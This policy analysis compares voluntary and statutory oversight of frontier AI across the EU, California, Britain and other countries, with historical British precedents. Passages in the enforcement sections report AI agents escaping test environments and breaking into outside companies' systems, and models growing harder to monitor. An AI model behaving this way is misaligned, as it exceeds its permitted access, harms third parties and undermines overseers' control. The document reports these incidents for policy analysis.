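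In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought the use of safety cases for AI was at an early stage and that developers and regulators needed more capacity to review them. Critics in other industries have warned that safety cases can create false confidence. SB 53 does not require them. The EU code comes closer to requiring them, because signatories must justify their acceptance criteria, but its framework duties do not mention safety cases by name.

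| Term | First user | Route | Legal form | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic, drawing on ARC Evals, 2023 | UK list of processes, Seoul commitments | EU code, SB 53, RAISE Act | A promise became a duty |
| Frontier AI | Popularised by a 2023 paper with authors from developers, think tanks and universities | UK summit, Seoul, SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act | Danger, then relative capability, then computing power defined it |
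| Capability thresholds | Anthropic and ARC Evals, 2023 | UK "risk thresholds", Seoul "intolerable" risks | "Risk tiers" in the EU code, "thresholds" in SB 53 | Developers still set them |
| Catastrophic risk | Researchers and Anthropic, 2023 | Drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 | Much less harm counts, but only from listed causes |
| Red-teaming | Armed forces and computer security | White House pledges, UK list, Seoul | "Adversarial testing" in the AI Act | Compulsory in the EU, missing from SB 53 |
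| Compute threshold | The 2023 paper proposed the idea; governments set the numbers | Biden's order, SB 1047 | AI Act, SB 53 | The EU's is ten times lower |
| Systemic risk | Financial regulation | EU law on online platforms | AI Act | The code concentrates on four risks |
| Risk acceptance criteria | Older safety-critical industries | UK list of processes | EU code | Developers write their own |
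| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Legal defence in Colorado's law, as passed, and in Texas | Following it gained legal value |
| Safety cases | Energy, petrochemicals and transport | Research papers, developers' policies | None in these laws | Still a proposal |

### Capture, reuse or the same authors?

The best evidence for regulatory capture is what California took out of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally.

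Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Industry pressure probably weakened the law, but through ordinary lobbying, much of it by groups that did not want a framework law at all. The law's use of the term "frontier AI framework" is weak evidence of that influence, because legislators could have kept the term and also required audits.

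An innocent explanation is that legislators reused the only practice available. It made sense to start with documents that the largest developers already produced. Governor Newsom had convened an expert group after vetoing SB 1047, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In the EU, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with what companies were already doing.

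Legislators reused an existing practice, but nobody had shown that frameworks prevent disasters. Anthropic compared parts of its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it", and British officials warned that some of their suggested processes might prove infeasible or undesirable. In November, METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with some material from SB 53, but said it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

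Many of the same people worked on these documents, which explains the similarities, including some of the vocabulary shared by Brussels and California, better than either capture or reuse does alone. After *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung co-wrote the paper on safety cases and became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Two other vice-chairs also worked on Californian policy. Anka Reuel helped write the state's expert report, and Marta Ziosi worked on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53. Christiano, whose idea Anthropic had adopted, reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) alongside Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the EU's drafting groups.

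This does not rule out capture, because the same small community includes people who work for developers. Among those who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Californian emergency office that receives developers' incident reports. Kevin Wei, who led the interview study of capture, also helped write the Carnegie report. But experts with such connections do not always agree with developers, and the British review panel included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI catastrophe.

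Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair for the EU code, had helped to set up the UK's institute. Some of the expertise that Britain built without a law therefore contributed to EU regulation, which also gives some support to the case for voluntary phases.

Common authorship best explains why the laws use similar terms. Legislators were willing to adopt those terms because there were few alternatives. Lobbying explains the weakness of the Californian duties better than it explains the similar terms.

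### Harms that the vocabulary leaves out

In 2023 Anthropic said its policy complemented its separate work on misinformation, bias and toxicity. The UK government made a similar division in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It acknowledged that AI could cause discrimination and mass automation, but preferred to leave these to existing international processes and national policy. The Bletchley summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control.

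SB 53 kept the division between catastrophic risk and other harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk with bias, misinformation and privacy. In its analysis, the Assembly committee listed job losses, market concentration and environmental damage among the risks of advanced AI, and said that bias and workforce displacement had already had real-world effects. The law covers none of these risks, but it does cover loss of control, which the committee described as still a matter of scientific debate.

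Legislators can reasonably reply that one law does not have to cover everything. American civil rights law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, including when an employer uses software to choose candidates. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act, which addressed "high-risk" systems and was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses, though they do not apply yet, and data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions. Competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act give regulators powers over dominant technology companies.

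Job losses are the biggest gap. Employment law can require a company to consult or warn its staff before mass redundancies, but it does not require a developer to assess whether its next model will put large numbers of people out of work. A frontier safety framework under SB 53 does not have to mention such job losses either, even if the developer expects them.

The omission also affects what governments learn. A frontier law requiring developers to measure discrimination or effects on employment would give officials evidence they could use under other laws. Instead, officials will receive more information about weapons, hacking and loss of control, the subjects AI safety institutes already know best.

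### Did any public test become law?

No test devised by the British or American AI institute appears in SB 53 or in the EU's AI Act. The numbers in SB 53 are for computing power, revenue, deaths, injuries and damage, and a regulator can count most of these without testing a model. The EU code gives the institutes a small role. Signatories looking for systemic risks must consider information from the international network of institutes if the AI Office has endorsed the network for this purpose. That could make an institute's findings matter legally, but it would not make its tests compulsory.

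The AI Act also requires developers to evaluate models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. A public tool such as the UK's Inspect could become one of these methods. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. But for now developers mostly choose the tests, and they don't need to get their own methods written into law if the law lets them use any method they choose.

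NIST's older work on face recognition shows that a public test can be written into law. Companies had voluntarily submitted their systems to NIST for testing. A 2022 Virginia law then required face recognition used by local police to score at least 98% on a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

Face recognition is much easier to turn into a legal standard, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Nobody has an equally clear way to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon. But the Virginia law came only three years after NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, about as long as the UK's institute has now existed.

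## How do governments that legislated compare with those that stayed voluntary?

The UK and the US built institutes that could test frontier models, and neither has since passed a national law on those models. The EU agreed on its law when it had hardly anyone who could test such models. If its AI Office has since become a capable regulator, a voluntary phase cannot be essential to building regulatory capacity. If the Office has struggled, the case for starting with a voluntary phase is stronger, though the struggle could have other causes.

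According to the OECD, the European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act entered into force about six months later, but negotiators had already settled its main terms, so the Commission knew what the Office would have to enforce.

### Hiring for the AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission described an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office took roughly two years to reach that size. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Office had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University to the post by the time its main enforcement powers began in August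 2026.

Pay was one problem. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax, which is good money in most of Europe. But developers pay their best technical staff far more, and the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete. Hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small to begin with.

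The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 people by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and no law to enforce. It could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and it started with more than twice the Office's money. At least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025, though the Office had also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Having a statute did not help the EU hire faster than Britain. But nothing in the AI Act required low pay or slow recruitment, so the difference reflects how the two governments employ people more than it reflects the choice between law and voluntary cooperation.

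Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told a member of the European Parliament (MEP) that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. The total of 140 overstates the number of staff working on enforcement, because the Office also promotes AI research and adoption. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people. The MEP Axel Voss had argued that those two units needed at least 200.

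The European Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for its AI Office in 2027, subject to that year's budget. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), seeks specialists in model evaluation, security and loss of control, as well as lawyers and case managers. Contracts last a year at first and can be extended to six years at most, so the Office will have to keep replacing the people it trains. A statute therefore does not guarantee that the state keeps its expertise, but the work will still exist when those people leave, because the Commission cannot drop its duties under the AI Act without asking the EU's legislators to change it.

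### Buying in the tests

The Office has bought some of the testing skill it could not hire. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9 million in total, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It divided the work into six lots. Five cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents
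- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks

In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks each of these contractors to hold workshops with the Office and work out how a model might cause harm. The contractors then propose thresholds and build new tests that stay private to the Commission. This could matter a good deal, because developers set their own thresholds under both the EU's code of practice and California's law. If the Office had its own thresholds, it could compare them with a developer's before deciding whether the developer's framework was adequate.

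A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the first lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its members, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the American institute. The EU may therefore be benefiting from experience that the American government funded during its voluntary phase. SecureBio does not say that it will reuse any of the American tests, and it may have had most of its expertise before either contract.

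Contracting is faster than hiring, and the Commission can keep using a test it owns after the contract ends. But the people who know why the test works, and when it stops working, will be employed elsewhere, so the Office needs enough experts of its own to notice a bad test. The consortium also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which means the Office is drawing on the same small community of experts that helped to write the code.

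### Who drafted the code?

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in fairly general terms, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Much of what critics fear from voluntary phases could also happen while a code like this is being drafted, because developers know more than officials about which rules would work.

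The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code from September 2024. They circulated drafts and took comments from some 1,000 participants at plenary sessions and workshops. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, then investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. Their main complaint, Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, is that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American technology companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and small companies mostly had to vote for questions and comments with emojis on an online platform. The groups' report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory), argues that large technology companies have fought hard against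 regulation of the most advanced models.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a series of workshops for developers. A stronger defence would have been that developers needed separate meetings because they would have to implement the code and knew things that others did not. The campaign groups say the meetings weakened the code, but nobody knows what the experts would have written without them.

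In March 2025, MEPs who had negotiated the Act told Virkkunen that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They had a point, since even the final code concentrates on four risks, a narrower scope than the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The two campaign groups also complained about the consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that one, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns a lot from generative AI. The groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity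 on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (European Ombudsman) describes a separate case, in which an MEP complained that the code departed from the Act and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be clearer about this.

Pressure also came from outside Europe. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused a few American companies of getting the Commission to put their interests ahead of those of the other participants.

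The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta took part in the workshops but refused to sign the finished code in July 2025. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Developers still influenced the details when a law came first, but their critics had more ways to object. MEPs could compare the drafts with a statute and identify what was missing, and people who thought the process unfair could complain to someone independent. Nobody can do the same with the White House's unpublished testing framework.

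### The year before enforcement

Frontier developers had to comply with the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach that year was very cooperative.

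This resembled the deadline that the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed for farm pollution. The EU's threat to make compliance mandatory was believable because the statute set the date, and postponing it would have required a new law. The British government also cooperated with developers while promising to legislate, but it never had a binding deadline.

The arrangement was a limited way to get access. In spring 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Anthropic to offer it access to Claude Mythos. Virkkunen pointed out that complying with requests for information and access would become mandatory in August.

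Since then the Office has been able to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed procedures for evaluations, including for access through programming interfaces, according to the law firm Sorainen.

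The Commission calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers when dialogue is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* suggests that the Office's choices in the first few months will determine whether developers take the code seriously.

### What the Office did next

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the questions covered how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. The Commission also pursued companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen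 confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

These requests give the Office an advantage over an institute that depends on goodwill, which can ask only one company at a time and has to accept a refusal. The Office could put similar questions to a whole industry, including companies that had never agreed to work with any government. The answers should let it compare developers' practices, which would help it decide what a reasonable safeguard is.

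By then several AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

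In November it sent both companies more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, the subject of research that AISI published in December.

An open letter that month asked EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Its signatories included two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to check claims such as how much computing power a company had used or how a model had scored. The Office has the legal right to check but probably too few people to do it often. The European Commission's *Commission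 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes other help the Office can draw on, including a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts and tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, because they can tell officials which claims to check.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. The Commission says a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. It is unclear how the Office can use its powers over a model that the developer is still testing and has not released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act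 reaches.

This is the best evidence from the EU for learning before legislating. Someone drafting the Act in 2026 would have written plainly that it covered testing and internal use. The EU has also had to correct other parts of the Act early. In 2026 it postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, and added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

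The EU is still better placed than Britain to deal with the same incidents. The Commission at least arguably has power over models in testing, and it can ask for clearer power. British officials learned just as much from the incidents, one of which happened in their own tests, but by the end of the year they had only a proposed clause in a cybersecurity bill.

### An incident that OpenAI did not report

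The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Act required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI did notify the EU about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

The company may have thought the May incident was not serious enough to report. Under the bargaining model, it may instead have withheld the incident because it was less well known and the Office could not yet fine anyone for hiding it. OpenAI publicly confirmed the Hugging Face attack within days, so telling the Commission about that one revealed little.

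Whether a fine changes this calculation depends on its size and on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion and thinks there is a 10% chance that officials will discover a hidden incident. The largest possible fine in the EU is 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so hiding the incident has an expected cost of up to

0.1 × $600 million = $60 million

In the earlier example, a firm that would lose 100 from a new law would reveal a hazard only if the expected penalty for hiding it was at least 7. If the law would cost this developer $500 million, the expected penalty would have to be at least $35 million for it to report the incident. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which gives an expected penalty of $100,000, so a developer that cared only about money would not report it.

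These numbers are invented, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A company that broke the law would also face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, which could cost more than the penalty. But the example suggests that a legal duty to report may not produce much more information than a voluntary agreement if the penalty is trivial and nobody checks.

### California's law as a source of evidence

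California has no institute that tests frontier models. Its legislators wrote SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, to make developers supply the evidence.

Large developers must follow a published safety framework and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every few months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give officials information about unreleased models that the public doesn't have and that voluntary testing before release usually misses.

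Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without identifying the companies.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury
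- loss of control that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. It could fall under the last category if it had deceived its developer, but the developer could dispute whether the deception had increased the risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore have missed several of the incidents that alarmed governments in the summer of 2026.

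*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government which acts early may lock in policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for later laws. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check the claims. Stephen Casper and colleagues similarly argued that ignorance is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

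How much the state learns from the law will depend on decisions officials are still making. Ziosi and colleagues mention decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention. A developer could easily comply with a vague framework, and officials would learn almost nothing from it.

They also say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing developers, and enough information about serious incidents. They say the state must also prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could make the technology advance much faster than officials can react.

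The first of these is the most serious weakness, since the approach depends on verification. Legislators removed independent audits from the bill before it passed, and the law gives the state no right to test a model. An emergency office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes will receive technical reports from some of the most sophisticated companies in the world. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report. California could use results from AISI or the EU, or pay outside evaluators as the EU does, but for now it is better able to obtain documents than to judge them.

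Many of the people who worked on the report are close to its subject. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the 2025 expert report that first proposed "trust but verify" for California, so he is partly assessing his own idea. One adviser, Mark Ghilarducci, used to run the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Jason Elliott, was a senior aide to Governor Newsom. Dean Ball advised the Trump White House on AI before joining OpenAI. One writer has moved to Anthropic, and two others have gone to Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. These ties make it less surprising that they call the law a "critical first step". However, the report lists the writers' and advisers' recent moves, and people with this experience probably give better practical advice than outsiders would.

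New York and Illinois have rules similar to California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, may build more expertise than SB 53 because staff in its new oversight office would work on AI full time. If officials in California and New York receive reports about the same incidents, they could also compare what a developer told each of them.

### South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia

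South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 and passed a framework act on AI the following month. The institute cannot have taught legislators much in that time, and they had been working on AI bills for years. The act took effect in January 2026 and gives the institute a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as California's, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

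Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, and it asks companies to cooperate. It has no penalties, so it gives officials hardly any power they lacked during the voluntary phase. But it commits the government to having an AI policy, with a headquarters led by the prime minister, and this may protect the funding of Japan's AI safety institute.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, then published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap until the act became law. It opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Two months later, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, which killed the bill but left the code in place. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

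Australia came closest to the sequence that supporters of voluntary phases describe, in which companies get used to rules before they become compulsory. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, nine of them essentially the same as the voluntary ones. But in December 2025 the government set the mandatory version aside in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws. A week earlier, it had announced an AI safety institute with A$29.9 million of funding.

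The table puts these four beside the EU and California.

| Jurisdiction | Order of events | Staff or budget | Legal powers | Use of earlier voluntary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, January 2024; AI Act, August 2024; code, July 2025; enforcement of frontier duties, August 2026 | More than 140 staff, 71 of them in the two enforcement units | Can demand information and access to models, fine up to 3% of turnover, and restrict or recall models | The code adapts developers' safety frameworks |
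| California | Veto of SB 1047, 2024; SB 53 passed September 2025, in force January 2026 | No testing institute | Reports from developers; penalties up to $1 million; no right to test models | The law makes developers' frameworks compulsory |
| South Korea | Institute, November 2024; act passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Institute sits in a state-funded research body | Investigations and corrective orders; fines up to 30 million won, suspended at first | Too little time for the institute's work to shape the act |
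| Japan | Institute, February 2024; act, 2025 | Institute sits in a public IT agency | Investigation and advice, no penalties | Policy still runs through guidelines |
| Canada | Bill, June 2022; code, September 2023; institute, November 2024; bill lapsed, January 2025 | C$50 million over five years for the institute | The proposed powers lapsed with the bill | The code was a stopgap for the bill |
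| Australia | Voluntary standard and proposed mandatory rules, September 2024; institute announced, November 2025; mandatory rules set aside, December 2025 | A$29.9 million for the institute | Existing laws only | Nine of ten voluntary guardrails would have become mandatory |

### Do voluntary phases lead to law?

Canada, Australia and the UK all had a voluntary phase and planned binding rules on AI, but none of them carried out the plan. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and the British bill grew to include copyright and stalled. Australia's ministers decided that existing laws were a better starting point. The voluntary measures do not seem to have been the main reason for these outcomes, but they made not legislating easier to defend, because each government could say that it was still doing something about AI.

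These cases count against the bargaining model's assumption that a government can keep developers cooperative by threatening to legislate. In the model, a firm's good behavior makes law less likely, but in Canada law became less likely because a prime minister resigned. A developer that expects political events like this to reduce the threat has a reason to wait instead of cooperating.

The four jurisdictions in the table that passed laws took different routes. Japan had a voluntary phase of more than a year and then passed a law without penalties. South Korea set up its institute and passed its act at almost the same time. The EU published ethics guidelines in 2019 and proposed its statute in 2021, before any developer had a frontier safety framework. California waited the longest, and its law draws most obviously on industry's experience, but the state had not run its own testing programme.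 None of the four built a large testing institute and then wrote a strong law based on what the institute had learned.

Governments chose whether to legislate or stay voluntary for reasons that also affected what happened later, so the comparison does not show that testing institutes prevent strong laws. Britain and Japan wanted AI companies to invest and were already wary of regulation, so they might have legislated slowly even without a testing institute. The EU regulates many kinds of product through detailed law and has few frontier developers to lose. Most leading developers are based in California, so they will obey a law passed there, an advantage that Canada and Australia do not have.

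The cases are also not independent. The EU hired from AISI, and its code drew on frameworks that companies wrote for voluntary summits. The EU might have produced a worse code if no government had gone through a voluntary phase, and developers might have offered Britain less if the EU had not been about to legislate.

The comparison is also early and could look quite different in 2029. By December 2026, SB 53 and South Korea's act had each been in force for less than a year, and the AI Office had been able to enforce frontier developers' duties for four months. Nobody knows yet whether the office will run a compulsory evaluation well or whether a court will uphold its first fine.

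The evidence still shows that a government can pass a law that obtains useful information before it becomes expert at testing, because the EU got answers from developers that no voluntary institute had questioned. It also shows that a voluntary phase does not automatically lead to legislation, even when ministers design it to. Eight or so governments are too few to support more precise conclusions, such as how much capacity a law adds.

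Comparing what each government learned about the same incident would be more informative than comparing whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with officials in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento. If those officials compared when, and in how much detail, each company told them about the May and July incidents, they could see whether a legal duty had made the same company more forthcoming.

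## What did voluntary phases leave behind in drug safety, embryo research and nanomaterials?

AI laws are too new to show the long-term effects of a voluntary phase, but three British voluntary phases in other fields ended between 1971 and 2008. In drug safety and embryo research, a voluntary body spent several years reviewing what companies or clinics were doing before Parliament created a statutory regulator. In nanotechnology, the government asked companies to report what they were making, and hardly any did.

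### The Dunlop Committee

Thalidomide, a drug many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it in 1961. In April 1963 the British government announced an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. It became known as the Dunlop Committee after its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop.

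The committee and its three sub-committees reviewed each new drug twice. They advised on the adequacy of its toxicity tests before the company tried it on patients, and of its clinical trials before the company released it for general use. The committee also collected evidence of side effects once a drug was on sale. In 1964 it started the Yellow Card scheme, which asked doctors and dentists to report suspected reactions on prepaid yellow cards.

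The committee had no legal power to stop a sale. But the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not test or market a new drug against the committee's advice, and a company that broke the promise would probably have struggled to persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. Companies also knew that a law was coming. In the same announcement, ministers said they were reviewing drug law "with a view to legislation" but did not want safety checks to wait for it. Two members of the group that proposed the scheme dissented because they thought a voluntary system would not meet the need.

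The plan to legislate survived a change of government. In April 1966 Labour's health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told MPs that the industry was cooperating fully but legislation was still necessary (Hansard, 1966). The Spectator (1970) called the voluntary scheme a "roaring success" and said Robinson had legislated only because he had attacked it in opposition. Whatever his reasons, he kept the plan to legislate even though companies were cooperating, whereas the bargaining model might suggest he would drop it. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and the new system took over in 1971.

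Much of the voluntary system carried over into the statutory one. The statutory Committee on Safety of Medicines took over from the Dunlop Committee in September 1971 with the same members, according to Hansard (1972). Fourteen government doctors were already reviewing new products and monitoring side effects before the Act took effect, and by 1978 there were posts for 20, according to Hansard (1978). The Dunlop Committee's two reviews became legal requirements. A company now needed a certificate before it tested a drug on people and a licence before it sold one, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. The Act required regulators to consider whether a drug worked as well as whether it was safe. Yellow Card reports went to the new committee.

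Officials tried out a procedure, and Parliament then made it compulsory and gave it to the people who knew how to run it. This is close to what supporters of voluntary phases hope for.

The new system also left older drugs unreviewed at first, as the old one had. The Dunlop Committee had reviewed new drugs, and when licensing began, about 39,000 products already on the market received licences automatically, according to *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), an official review. Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that campaigners have long blamed for birth defects, was one of the older drugs that stayed in use. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that the government set up a committee to review old drugs in 1975, in response to a European directive, and that the review took until 1990. The voluntary phase may not have caused this gap, since a division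 with 14 doctors could not have examined 39,000 products quickly under any system, but eight years of voluntary review had done little to reduce the backlog.

The public learned little from either system. The Dunlop Committee published annual reports but did not normally name the drugs that companies had submitted, according to Hansard (1972). Under the Medicines Act, it was an offence for committee members to disclose what they had learned, except as part of their duties. The National Archives' *Ministry of Health and Department of Health and Social Security* lists the two committees' files as a single series, closed for 30 years. When the MP Laurie Pavitt asked for restrictions on members taking paid jobs with drug companies after they had served, the minister refused, citing the secrecy rule. That rule protected companies' data but did not address the worry that a member might treat a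 future employer leniently.

The statutory system was also slow. Hartley and Maynard (1982) reported long delays to clinical trials and discussed going back to a voluntary scheme. The drug industry's trade association had set up their publisher, the Office of Health Economics. But the official review of 1987 also found serious delays, with important new drugs waiting up to two years on average for a licence when European rules allowed 210 days. The reviewers blamed poor organisation, bad computing and staffing problems rather than especially careful assessment.

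### Licensing embryo research before there was a law

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and research on human embryos. The committee took evidence from around 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. In 1984 it recommended a statutory licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

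Many politicians wanted to ban embryo research. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) uses archives to show how scientists responded. Within days of a hostile debate in the House of Lords, the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public research money, was discussing voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. An internal MRC memo said that the health minister was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was expected to suggest self-regulation too. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents kept speaking until it ran out of time.

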